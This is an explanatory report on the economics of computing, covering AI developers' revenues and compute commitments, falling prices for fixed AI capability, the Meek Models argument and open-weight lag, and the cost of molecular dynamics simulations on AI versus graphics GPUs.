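Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue in 2025 was about $4.6 billion, less than it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was 1,368% higher than a year earlier and computing costs were 300% higher, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The company made its first operating profit that quarter, close to $1 billion.

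Revenue rose another 47% in the third quarter, to $16.96 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But computing costs rose faster, to nearly $10 billion (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Revenue per dollar of computing therefore fell from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third.

Anthropic can also draw on investors. According to its closing statement, it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 (Anthropic (2026)), which comes to $93.5 billion before fees. That would pay for about 240 training runs like Grok 4's. It sold another $26 billion of shares privately. In June it already had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly all of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

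OpenAI is in a weaker position, and its figures are less reliable. Its revenue grew from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026) takes its figure for 2025 spending, $34 billion, from audited documents, and the Financial Times confirmed it. The 2026 figures come only from press reports. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, gives third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion.

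| Company and period | Revenue | Costs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion in total | Audited documents seen by Zitron |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | about $10 billion | about $21 billion in total | Press report relayed by Sostav |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion for computing | Prospectus |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $9.0 billion for computing | Prospectus |
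| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion for computing | Khaleej Times and Epoch AI |

OpenAI's annualised revenue, which scales revenue from the latest short period up to a full year, is more flattering. A source told Reuters in October that OpenAI had reported $50 billion to investors and projected $70 billion by the end of the year, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue amounts to only $40 billion a year. The $40 billion and $50 billion figures can both be right if revenue was rising quickly, but a company looking for investors has a reason to quote the higher one.

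OpenAI's spending has also exceeded its plans. Unnamed sources told The Information that the company would use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast (*OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*, 2026). Its plan for future spending on computing grew from $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

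Long contracts for computing are a much greater risk to these companies than any single run. Tom's Hardware puts Anthropic's contracts at about $800 billion, while Reuters gives $518 billion and the Wall Street Journal about $450 billion for cloud computing alone. The Tom's Hardware total is the highest partly because it includes estimates and the maximum values of contracts that Anthropic may not use in full. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, xAI's successor, on 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the computing. If computing prices fell sharply, Anthropic could still have to pay the old prices under some of its contracts.

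Smaller companies can't train at this scale, but they can still release models. Z.ai spent less than half as much on all its research and development computing over a year as Grok 4's final run cost. Its final runs cost about $27 million in total, and MiniMax's cost about $32 million.

Many governments could afford a run like Grok 4's, though it would take up a large share of what they now spend on AI research. The budget of ARIA's Scaling Compute programme, nearly £100 million, would cover about a quarter of one. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies share the cost through a joint project with companies. He argues that this would be more legitimate and secure than leaving frontier training to large technology companies or single states. He bases his case on a projection that a run in 2030 could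 use 2 × 10^29 operations, 400 times as many as Grok 4, and need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. There would be much less reason for a joint project if scaling stopped yielding worthwhile gains or better methods made large runs unnecessary.

Belfield writes that no academic group could raise the money for future frontier runs, and this is already true of current ones. A research group with eight H100s would need about 3,500 years to match the chip-hours used to train Grok 4. A $1 million grant would buy 500,000 hours at $2 each, or 0.2% of that total. That is still about twice the computing that went into GPT-3, so academics can train models that would have been at the frontier in 2020. Cottier and colleagues worry that if only a few companies can work at the frontier, fewer perspectives will shape the technology and the public will have less oversight of it. But they also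 note that a small number of developers might find it easier to agree on safety measures.

### How long spending can outgrow chip improvements

If the cost of the largest run grew by a factor of 3.5 each year, it would rise from $490 million in mid-2025 to $1 trillion in mid-2031. If it grew by a factor of 2.4, it would reach $1 trillion in 2034. Total spending on research and development computing would reach that level sooner, because it is already several times larger than the cost of the final runs.

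The case for continued growth in the next few years is fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, and Anthropic's share sale three months later supports this. Epoch AI also estimates that most of the world's AI computing doesn't go to frontier AI, so the leading developers can expand their computing faster than the total supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it.

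The training compute of frontier models can't outgrow the supply of AI chips for long. It grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the largest training run's share of new computing power would double every year.

A comparison in dollars leads to a similar conclusion. According to Epoch AI (2026), OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, and Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's computing bill triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects over $1 trillion for 2027. If that investment kept growing by 45% a year, it would reach about $2.1 trillion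 in 2029. If their bills also kept growing at the same rates, OpenAI and Anthropic would together be spending $3.9 trillion on computing that year, nearly twice the cloud companies' investment. A data centre earns rent for several years, so yearly bills and investment aren't directly comparable, but the gap is too large for this difference to close.

So the developers' spending will have to slow before the end of the decade, unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster. Epoch AI says greatly accelerating the production of computing would require dramatic economic changes, because AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Investors could also lose patience earlier. Khaleej Times reports that chipmakers and cloud companies came under pressure in the weeks before Anthropic's listing because of their valuations and the rising cost of data centres.

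Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, a developer usually does better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped lengthening and developers added machines no faster than before, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year instead of 5. The cost of the largest run would still grow by a factor of about 2.4 a year, down from about 3.4.

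## The cost of a fixed level of AI capability

Training the best AI model costs more every year, but matching the best model of a year or two ago costs far less than it did then. This is partly because computing has become cheaper and partly because developers keep finding ways to do the same job with fewer operations.

### Two savings that multiply

Algorithmic efficiency means how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. Better training methods and model designs improve it, and most estimates also count better training data. The cost of a job is the number of operations it needs divided by the number a dollar buys, so gains from algorithms and hardware multiply. If better algorithms cut the operations needed to a third each year, and better hardware lets a dollar buy 1.5 times as many each year, the cost of a given result falls by a factor of 3 × 1.5 =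 4.5 each year. A result that costs $1 million today would then cost about $11,000 after three years. With the hardware gains alone, it would cost about $296,000.

This applies to both training and running a model, though the rates may differ. Most of the evidence is about running models, because companies publish what they charge for use but rarely say what training cost.

### The price of a given score

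Companies charge for their models by the token, a word or part of a word. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford estimate that the price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or by a factor of about 19 a year. Epoch AI found that the price per token of matching scores that leading models had reached on six benchmarks, or standard tests, fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The fastest falls were all recent, and Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

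Prices per token can mislead, because newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model costs $1 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens on a problem. A newer model that is half the price per token but uses 5,000 tokens on the same problem costs 2.5 times as much per answer.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) therefore calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices came from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks the AI market, and cover April 2024 to November 2025. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering tasks). The data ranged from 138 prices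 for 93 models on GPQA Diamond to 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t + error

Here t is time in years, and β₂ measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score. The logit of a score s is ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so going from 73% to 88% counts as much as going from 50% to 73%. The main results include only best-value models, meaning those no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year.

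| Benchmark | Best-value models | 90% interval | All models | Best-value open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6 | – |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a fixed level of AI capability has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Their estimate for software engineering is so uncertain that the price may not have fallen at all.

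The last column covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues divided the falls in that column by 1.43 to remove the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a fall of about 3.2 times a year due to algorithms. Dividing by 1.43 treats Rahman's 30% a year as a fall in price. Treating it as a gain in performance per dollar would give about 3.5, and using Epoch AI's later estimate of 49% would give 3.1.

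The choice of models affects the result more than the choice of hardware estimate. Among all the open-weight models tested on GPQA Diamond, including poor-value ones, the price of a given score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than hardware improvements alone should have achieved. The estimated factor of about 3 a year therefore describes the best-value models.

### New abilities get cheaper fastest

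The price falls fastest for scores that only the best models have recently reached. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range.

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI written with Luke Emberson, measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost has fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the fall is about 66% a quarter (a factor of 75 a year) when a score is first reached and slows to 32% a quarter (a factor of 4.7 a year) after two years.

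A single example can therefore exaggerate the trend. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. (They date it to 31 January 2025, so they may mean the smaller o3-mini, because the full o3 came out in April.) Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, points out that by mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna achieved roughly the same score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, far above the average. Roodman and Bye also describe the 13-fold yearly fall as a five-year trend, but *The price of AI is crashing*, published by Tom's Hardware, notes that the figures before 2023 are extrapolations.

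Shrinking profit margins probably explain part of the early fall in price. A company whose model can do something new can charge a high price until rivals catch up, and the price may then fall much faster than the cost of running the model. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, so a cheap model with the same score as an older, expensive one may be less useful for other work.

### Price per token and price per task

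Price indexes show a much slower fall. Statistical agencies usually track the price of each existing product, but AI companies tend to leave a model's price alone and release a better model at a similar price, so an index of existing models misses most of the improvement. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price per token changed for models of equal capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, prices of existing models fell by 7% a year, while prices at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10 to 59%).

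A 40% fall makes tokens 1.7 times cheaper each year, compared with 13 times in Roodman's report. Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, whereas Roodman follows the cheapest. That doesn't fully explain the difference, because even the lowest price per token that Zhu found for highly capable models fell only by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Most of the rest may come from token use, because Roodman's method counts a model as cheaper if it reaches a score with fewer tokens, and Zhu's main index doesn't.

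Zhu's rate also depends on a few benchmarks. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones show signs that newer models were trained on their questions. Leaving out those six hardly changes the ranking of the models but slows the fall to around 30% a year. This is because the index values improvements using the estimated price difference between more and less capable models, which is smaller without those benchmarks. The index fell in steps, when companies released cheap new models, and didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

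Buyers care more about the price of a completed task than the price per token. In August 2026, the first version of *The Price of Intelligence* concluded that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Zhu withdrew that result in November. Some of the revised estimates, converted here to percentages, show the price rising, while others show it falling.

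| Period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to July 2026 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 to July 2026 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 to July 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The three estimates cover different months and use somewhat different methods, and every interval includes both a rise and a fall. Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in the Epoch AI report over that period, too few to test the report's finding.

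Spending records can overstate how much cheaper a given level of capability has become, because businesses also save by choosing weaker models. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that American businesses paid 68 cents per million tokens in September 2026, down from $1.15 in March. But frontier models' share of their use fell from 53% in early August to 45% by September, so some of the saving came from the switch to weaker models.

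### The best model costs more to run

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running the highest-scoring model at each date on each benchmark. That cost rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. The cost of setting a record can rise while the price of a given score falls. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a new record takes 100 times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark.

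Some of the progress in benchmark scores came from spending more to run the models. When Gundlach and colleagues held that cost constant, best-value models improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond and only 15 to 19% more slowly on the other two benchmarks.

The cost per task can also rise because the tasks are harder. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that models now cost more per task because they complete longer ones. It uses measurements by METR, which estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. At that length, the best models cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share hasn't risen as models have improved. In a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps. The cost of using the best model can therefore rise for years while AI remains cheaper than human labour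 for the tasks it can do.

### How fast training gets more efficient

Estimates of how quickly training algorithms improve vary widely. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that better algorithms double the effective amount of computing every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Later estimates are higher. One is a factor of about 6 a year, with a very wide interval, and others range from 16 to 60 a year for developers catching up with a level of capability others have already reached.

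The estimates hold different measures of capability fixed. Ho and colleagues measured how much computation a model needs to predict text with a given accuracy. Estimates based on benchmark scores can be higher, because better data and extra training on similar problems can raise a model's score without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a stronger one, raises the catch-up estimates further. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 operations, and a rival uses that model's answers to reach the same scores with 10^24. The rival used a hundredth of the computing, but only because the first model already existed. The catch-up rate measures how quickly the computing that followers need to match an existing ability falls, and it overstates how much further a leader can get with the same chips.

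Some improvements also help only in large models. One example is the mixture-of-experts design, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. In *The Price of Progress*, ordinary open-weight models were the cheapest way to get low scores on GPQA Diamond, while mixture-of-experts models were often cheaper for higher scores. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that each part must reach a certain size to be useful. Gains of this kind would appear in full in a study of the largest models but not in a study of small ones.

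Forecasts of when an expensive model will become cheap to reproduce depend heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year, training a model as good as the $490 million Grok 4 would cost $1 million after 4.3 years with a 2.8-fold annual improvement in algorithmic efficiency, after 2.8 years with a 6-fold improvement, and after about 1.4 years with a 60-fold improvement.

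### The Meek Models argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that cheap "meek" models will eventually come close to the best ones, even if the leading developers keep increasing their spending exponentially. The argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. For well-designed training runs, loss falls with training compute C approximately as

L(C) = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

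A loss of 1.7 would remain even with unlimited computing, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Ten times as much computing removes about 30% of the loss above 1.7. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of what is left, so the improvements get smaller.

Now suppose that two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. The meek developer spends $1,000 on every new model. Hardware improves 1.4 times a year and algorithms 2.8 times, so the effective computing that this budget buys grows 3.9 times a year. The leader gets the same improvements and also spends 3.57 times as much each year, so its effective computing grows 14 times a year. After t years, the gap between their losses is

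gap = 1070 × (10^20)^(−0.155) × (3.9^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t))

The gap in loss between the leader and the meek developer starts at zero and grows while the leader's extra spending still brings large gains. It peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, because the leader can reduce its loss only slightly further while the meek developer is still improving.

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's budget | Gap in loss |
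|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

By year 20, the leader would be spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year, so its budget would have to stop growing well before then. Once it did, the gap would still shrink by about 19% a year, as long as hardware and algorithms kept improving for both developers. If that shared progress stopped, or if the leader kept its best algorithms secret, the meek developer could not catch up. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

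People who only want to run a model catch up sooner. Based on the slowest of Epoch AI's price trends, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that a fixed budget per token pays for an effectively nine times larger model each year. Developers need about 100 times as much computing to train a model ten times larger, so the user's budget soon covers models that were very expensive to train. Eventually it covers the best model available, if the developer sells access near cost or releases the weights.

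### Small gaps in loss and large gaps in ability

Models with slightly different losses can differ greatly in ability, as Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson acknowledge. Loss is an average over all the text a model predicts, and some abilities affect only a small part of that text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learned arithmetic might cut its loss on those tokens by 3, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0003, far less than the gap that remains after 20 years.

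Small differences also add up in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake in 37% of attempts, compared with 13% for one that gets each step right 98% of the time. In the paper's own model, the leader keeps its advantage longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. In competition, such as that between attackers and defenders, being slightly better may be enough to win most of the time.

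Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the argument, because the scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed collection of human text. Models that learn by attempting tasks, or from data that other models generate, can acquire skills that this text doesn't contain. Extra computing may therefore still improve them much more than the formula predicts. Since the leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the argument describes how well models predict text much better than it forecasts their abilities.

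The evidence from actual models is mixed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson compared the best model overall with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had converged quickly. When they compared models by size instead, a rough measure of training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. Scores can also converge because the best models are already close to the maximum score.

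### How far open-weight models lag

Open-weight models provide another test, because their developers usually spend less than the leading developers. *The Price of Progress* cites a lag of a few months to a year between open-weight models and the frontier. Epoch AI found in 2025 that even open models small enough to run on a consumer GPU trailed the frontier by a year or less. In November 2025, open-weight models were also the cheapest way to reach most low and medium scores on GPQA Diamond, though closed models generally had the highest scores.

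The gap has not been shrinking steadily. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. If these percentages refer to ratings on the Arena leaderboard, where people vote on which of two answers is better, the March 2026 lead is about 50 points, and people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time. This advantage is small, but easy questions may not show how much better the closed model is at difficult work.

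In the model behind the Meek Models argument, the gap in loss eventually shrinks but the lag in time keeps growing, so a constant lag wouldn't confirm the argument. The meek developer needs 9.7 years to reach the level the leader reaches in five, a lag of 4.7 years. Open-weight developers have stayed much closer, probably because their budgets also grow and they can learn from the leaders' models. Closed developers can also use their own advances to sell older abilities cheaply, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Luna. Tabarrok considers this one reason open models threaten closed developers less than they may seem to.

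For regulators, the time lag matters more than the difference in loss. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson describe a "governance window" when only a few large developers have a powerful capability and governments can regulate them directly. The European Union's rules focus on models trained with more than 10^25 operations. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations without exceeding that threshold after about 2.2 years. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, it would take ten months.

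## The cost of simulating molecules

Running the same molecular simulation gets cheaper over time, but its cost falls more slowly than the cost of repeating an AI training run, because simulation programs can't use much of what chipmakers have added for AI. Cheaper chips let chemists buy more simulated time in total, but they don't directly help when a chemist needs a single run longer than any machine can finish, or when the forces used in the simulation are inaccurate.

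### One step of molecular dynamics

A molecular dynamics program repeatedly calculates the forces on atoms and moves them. If each step covers 2 femtoseconds, simulating a microsecond takes 500 million steps, and simulating a millisecond takes 500 billion. Some programs make the hydrogen atoms heavier, which slows the fastest vibrations and allows steps of 4 femtoseconds.

Nearly all the computation goes into calculating the forces on the atoms. The program gets these from a force field, a set of formulas and fitted constants that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021), a talk about a chip built for such simulations, divides the forces into bonded, near and distant ones. Bonded forces take little computation. The program treats a chemical bond as a spring with energy k(r − r₀)², where r is the bond's length and r₀ its resting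 length, and uses similar formulas for angles and twists.

Atoms that are close together but not bonded take much more work. A system of 80,000 atoms has 3.2 billion pairs. If the program considers only pairs within 0.8 nanometres, a common cutoff, each atom has about 200 neighbours and about 8 million pairs remain.

The program must still calculate the electrical forces beyond the cutoff. The force between two charges falls with the square of the distance, but the number of atoms within that distance grows with its cube, so distant atoms together have a significant effect. Programs usually spread the charges over a grid and calculate their combined effect with a fast Fourier transform. With this method, the work grows as N log N, where N is the number of atoms (Middleton and Cordiner, 2025, *Design Considerations for Hardware Based Acceleration of Molecular Dynamics*). Doubling the atoms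 therefore slightly more than doubles the work.

Most of those atoms are usually in the water. In a 61,000-atom test system used by HECBioSim, a British consortium for biomolecular simulation, 3,500 atoms belong to the protein and 58,000 to the water. Replacing the water with a continuous medium can make some simulations up to 100 times faster, but it removes the water's viscosity, so the simulated events no longer happen at realistic speeds.

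### Dollars per microsecond

Simulation speeds are usually given in nanoseconds of simulated time per day of computing. The cost of a microsecond follows directly:

cost = (1,000 ÷ nanoseconds per day) × 24 × price per chip-hour

In 2024 NHR@FAU, a supercomputing centre at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, timed GROMACS, a widely used simulation program, on several Nvidia chips. The table converts those speeds into rental and ownership costs. The rental column uses $3.92 an hour, the median price cloud companies posted for an H100 in early November 2026. The ownership column takes NHR@FAU's figure of €7,259 for an L40S, a chip designed partly for graphics, and spreads it over five years of constant use.

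| System | Atoms | H100, ns per day | Rented H100, per microsecond | L40S, ns per day | Owned L40S, per microsecond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA in water | 31,889 | 1,033 | $91 | 1,220 | €3 |
| Protein in a membrane | 80,289 | 400 | $235 | 472 | €8 |
| Protein in water | 170,320 | 205 | $459 | 229 | €17 |
| Membrane channel | 615,924 | 64 | $1,480 | 68 | €58 |
| Virus protein | 1,066,628 | 38 | $2,510 | 38 | €105 |

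The ownership figures include only the price of the card. Even if the server, electricity and idle time quadrupled the cost, a laboratory that owned L40S cards would pay far less than one that rented H100s on demand.

Renting chips for simulations has also become more expensive recently, because renters compete with AI companies for the same chips. On a one-year contract, simulating a microsecond of the membrane protein would have cost $102 at the H100 rent of October 2025 and $141 five months later.

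Over a longer period, the cost of a fixed simulation has clearly fallen. *ACEMD* (2009) describes one of the first simulation programs designed for GPUs, which took a few weeks to simulate a microsecond on a suitable workstation. Exxact's *AMBER 24 GPU Benchmarks on NVIDIA GeForce, RTX, and Data Center GPUs* reports that in September 2025 an RTX 5090 gaming card running AMBER, another common simulation program, simulated 1,633 nanoseconds a day for a small protein in water. At that rate, a microsecond takes 15 hours. If "a few weeks" meant two to six, speed grew by 21 to 29% a year. The comparison is rough because the workstations and the simulated molecules differed, but it suggests slower progress than in AI computing per dollar, which has grown by 41 to 49% a year.

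Some of the gain came from software. On the same A100 chip, the 2024 version of GROMACS ran NHR@FAU's benchmarks 3% to 45% faster than the 2021 version.

The cost of repeating the same simulation falls by perhaps a fifth each year. If the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by 25% a year, a chemist would have to wait about 31 years to simulate a thousand times as much at the same cost.

### Why AI chips are often poor value

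NHR@FAU also divided each chip's speed by its purchase price. The L40S gave 4.7 times as much simulation per euro as the H100, and the older A40 gave 3.7 times as much. GROMACS runs only on a GPU's ordinary cores, so buyers of an H100 also pay for tensor cores that the simulation doesn't use.

The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because both chips also need a server. For the membrane protein, the L40S gives 5 times as much simulation per euro based on card prices alone, but 3.4 times as much if each card needs another €5,000 of equipment.

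AMBER benchmarks lead to a similar conclusion. Guest and Munoz Criollo, in *The Performance of GPU-enabled Molecular Dynamics (MD) Community Codes*, found that an H100 simulated a block of cellulose in water 31% faster than an L40S. At NHR@FAU's prices, the H100 cost 4.2 times as much.

The Blackwell generation of chips gave AI developers much more computing per dollar, but brought little or no such gain for these simulations. In Exxact's tests, a B200 was 1.5 times as fast as an H100 on a virus of about a million atoms, 1.1 times as fast on a 91,000-atom protein system, and slightly slower on the smallest protein in water. At posted rents of $7.99 an hour for the B200 and $3.92 for the H100, simulating a microsecond costs 33% to 111% more on the B200. Exxact tested the slower version of the H100, so a comparison with the faster version would probably be even less favourable to the B200.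 The much cheaper RTX 5090 came within 4% of the B200's speed on the virus and was faster on the smaller systems. Although Exxact sells all of these chips, it advises against buying AI chips only for molecular dynamics.

AI chips can still run molecular simulations very fast. HECBioSim describes the molecular dynamics performance of the GH200, which combines an H100-type GPU with an Nvidia CPU, as excellent. A university that has already bought such chips for AI can use them for simulation at little extra cost. It can also make better use of each chip by running several small simulations on it at once.

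The best chip also depends on the number format. Ordinary molecular dynamics mostly needs FP32. AMBER's standard GPU version calculates each force in FP32 and adds the forces up as 64-bit integers, so that rounding errors don't build up. Shorter AI formats would make the forces too imprecise. Middleton and Cordiner warn that manufacturers are now giving up 32-bit as well as 64-bit circuits to make room for AI formats.

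Quantum-chemical calculations, which work out how electrons behave, usually need FP64 for at least part of the work, and 64-bit computing per dollar has improved much more slowly. These calculations often find a small difference between two large energies. The total energy of a large molecule may be around 10,000 hartrees (the usual unit in quantum chemistry). Near that value, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.6 kilocalories per mole apart, while a difference of one kilocalorie per mole can decide which of two drug candidates looks better. Programs can use shorter formats for some of the calculation, but not for steps where rounding errors would accumulate. The L40S and RTX 5090 work well for ordinary molecular dynamics but are therefore poor choices for much of quantum chemistry.

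### Many short runs

In 2012 Harvey and De Fabritiis argued that simulation was held back by the cost of hardware and electricity, not, as was commonly thought, by the short time a single run could cover. They thought this cost limited both the length of runs and the number a laboratory could carry out at once. Both had helped to write ACEMD, and they expected cheap GPUs to make simulation a key technology in drug discovery.

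Many short runs can sometimes replace a long one. Suppose a drug molecule takes a millisecond on average to reach its binding site, and is equally likely to reach it in any microsecond. A thousand runs of one microsecond then have a 63% chance (1 − e^(−1)) of including at least one binding event, the same as a single run of one millisecond. A laboratory with a thousand chips could do them all at once.

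Harvey and De Fabritiis also relied on Markov state models, which extend this idea to processes with several stages. The researcher sorts the simulated positions into states and counts how often the molecule moves between each pair of states in a fixed time τ. The counts give a matrix T of probabilities, and

p(nτ) = p(0) × T^n

where p lists the probability of being in each state. The model can predict events slower than any of the runs behind it. It assumes that the next move depends only on the current state, and it can't include a state that none of the runs reached.

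Cost now prevents much less of this work than it did in 2012. Simulating the membrane protein for a total of one millisecond would cost $235,000 on rented H100s. Ten L40S cards, costing about €73,000, would finish it in seven months and could then do other work. Electricity for the cards would cost only $1,400 to $3,600 at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so power is now a small part of the total cost. *Drug Discovery and Molecular Dynamics*, a review from about 2017 by Martínez-Rosell, Giorgino and colleagues including Harvey and De Fabritiis, reported that higher throughput had opened the way to simulations in the millisecond range.

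Harvey and De Fabritiis were therefore largely right about questions that many short runs can answer, and the fall in cost they welcomed has since removed much of the obstacle to answering them. Their argument is weaker for questions that need one long run, because a laboratory can't make a single run much longer by spending more on ordinary chips.

### The length of one trajectory

A trajectory is the path the atoms follow in one simulation run. Its steps must be computed in order, so extra chips can speed it up only by splitting the work within each step. The chips must then exchange atom positions at every step, and beyond a certain number of chips, this exchange takes more time than the extra chips save.

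Adding processor cores can soon stop making a simulation faster. In Guest and Munoz Criollo's tests on cellulose, 192 ordinary processor cores simulated 9.2 nanoseconds a day. Doubling the cores raised this to 13.9, and tripling them to 15.3, but with four times as many cores it fell to 14.5. More GPUs often don't help either. In public benchmarks listed in the Digital Research Alliance of Canada's *Molecular Dynamics Performance Guide*, a 239,000-atom system ran at 18.7 nanoseconds a day on one A100 GPU and 17.1 on two.

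Newer chips don't speed up small simulations much, because small simulations have too few atoms to keep thousands of cores busy. In Exxact's tests of a 23,558-atom protein system, the fastest chip was the RTX 6000 Ada, which is a generation older than the RTX 5090 and the B200. Drug designers often simulate systems of this size. *Fully Integrated On-FPGA Molecular Dynamics Simulations* (2019) gives 20,000 to 50,000 particles as the common range and describes running such simulations across many processors as a persistent problem.

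*Breaking the mold* (Perez, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) collects the highest published simulation speeds since 1964, when a simulation of liquid argon took 40 seconds per step. Simulation speeds rose about tenfold a decade from 1970 to 2005, as processors' clock speeds did. Clock speeds then stopped rising because faster chips would have overheated. Since 2010, the fastest simulations on ordinary hardware have stayed between 10,000 and 100,000 steps per second. The only exceptions are some recent results on a very unusual chip.

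The longest protein simulations nevertheless grew from 8.8 picoseconds in 1977 to microseconds in the 2000s and milliseconds since 2010, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023). Special machines made much of the jump to milliseconds possible. Even an RTX 5090 would take 20 months to simulate one millisecond of a small protein.

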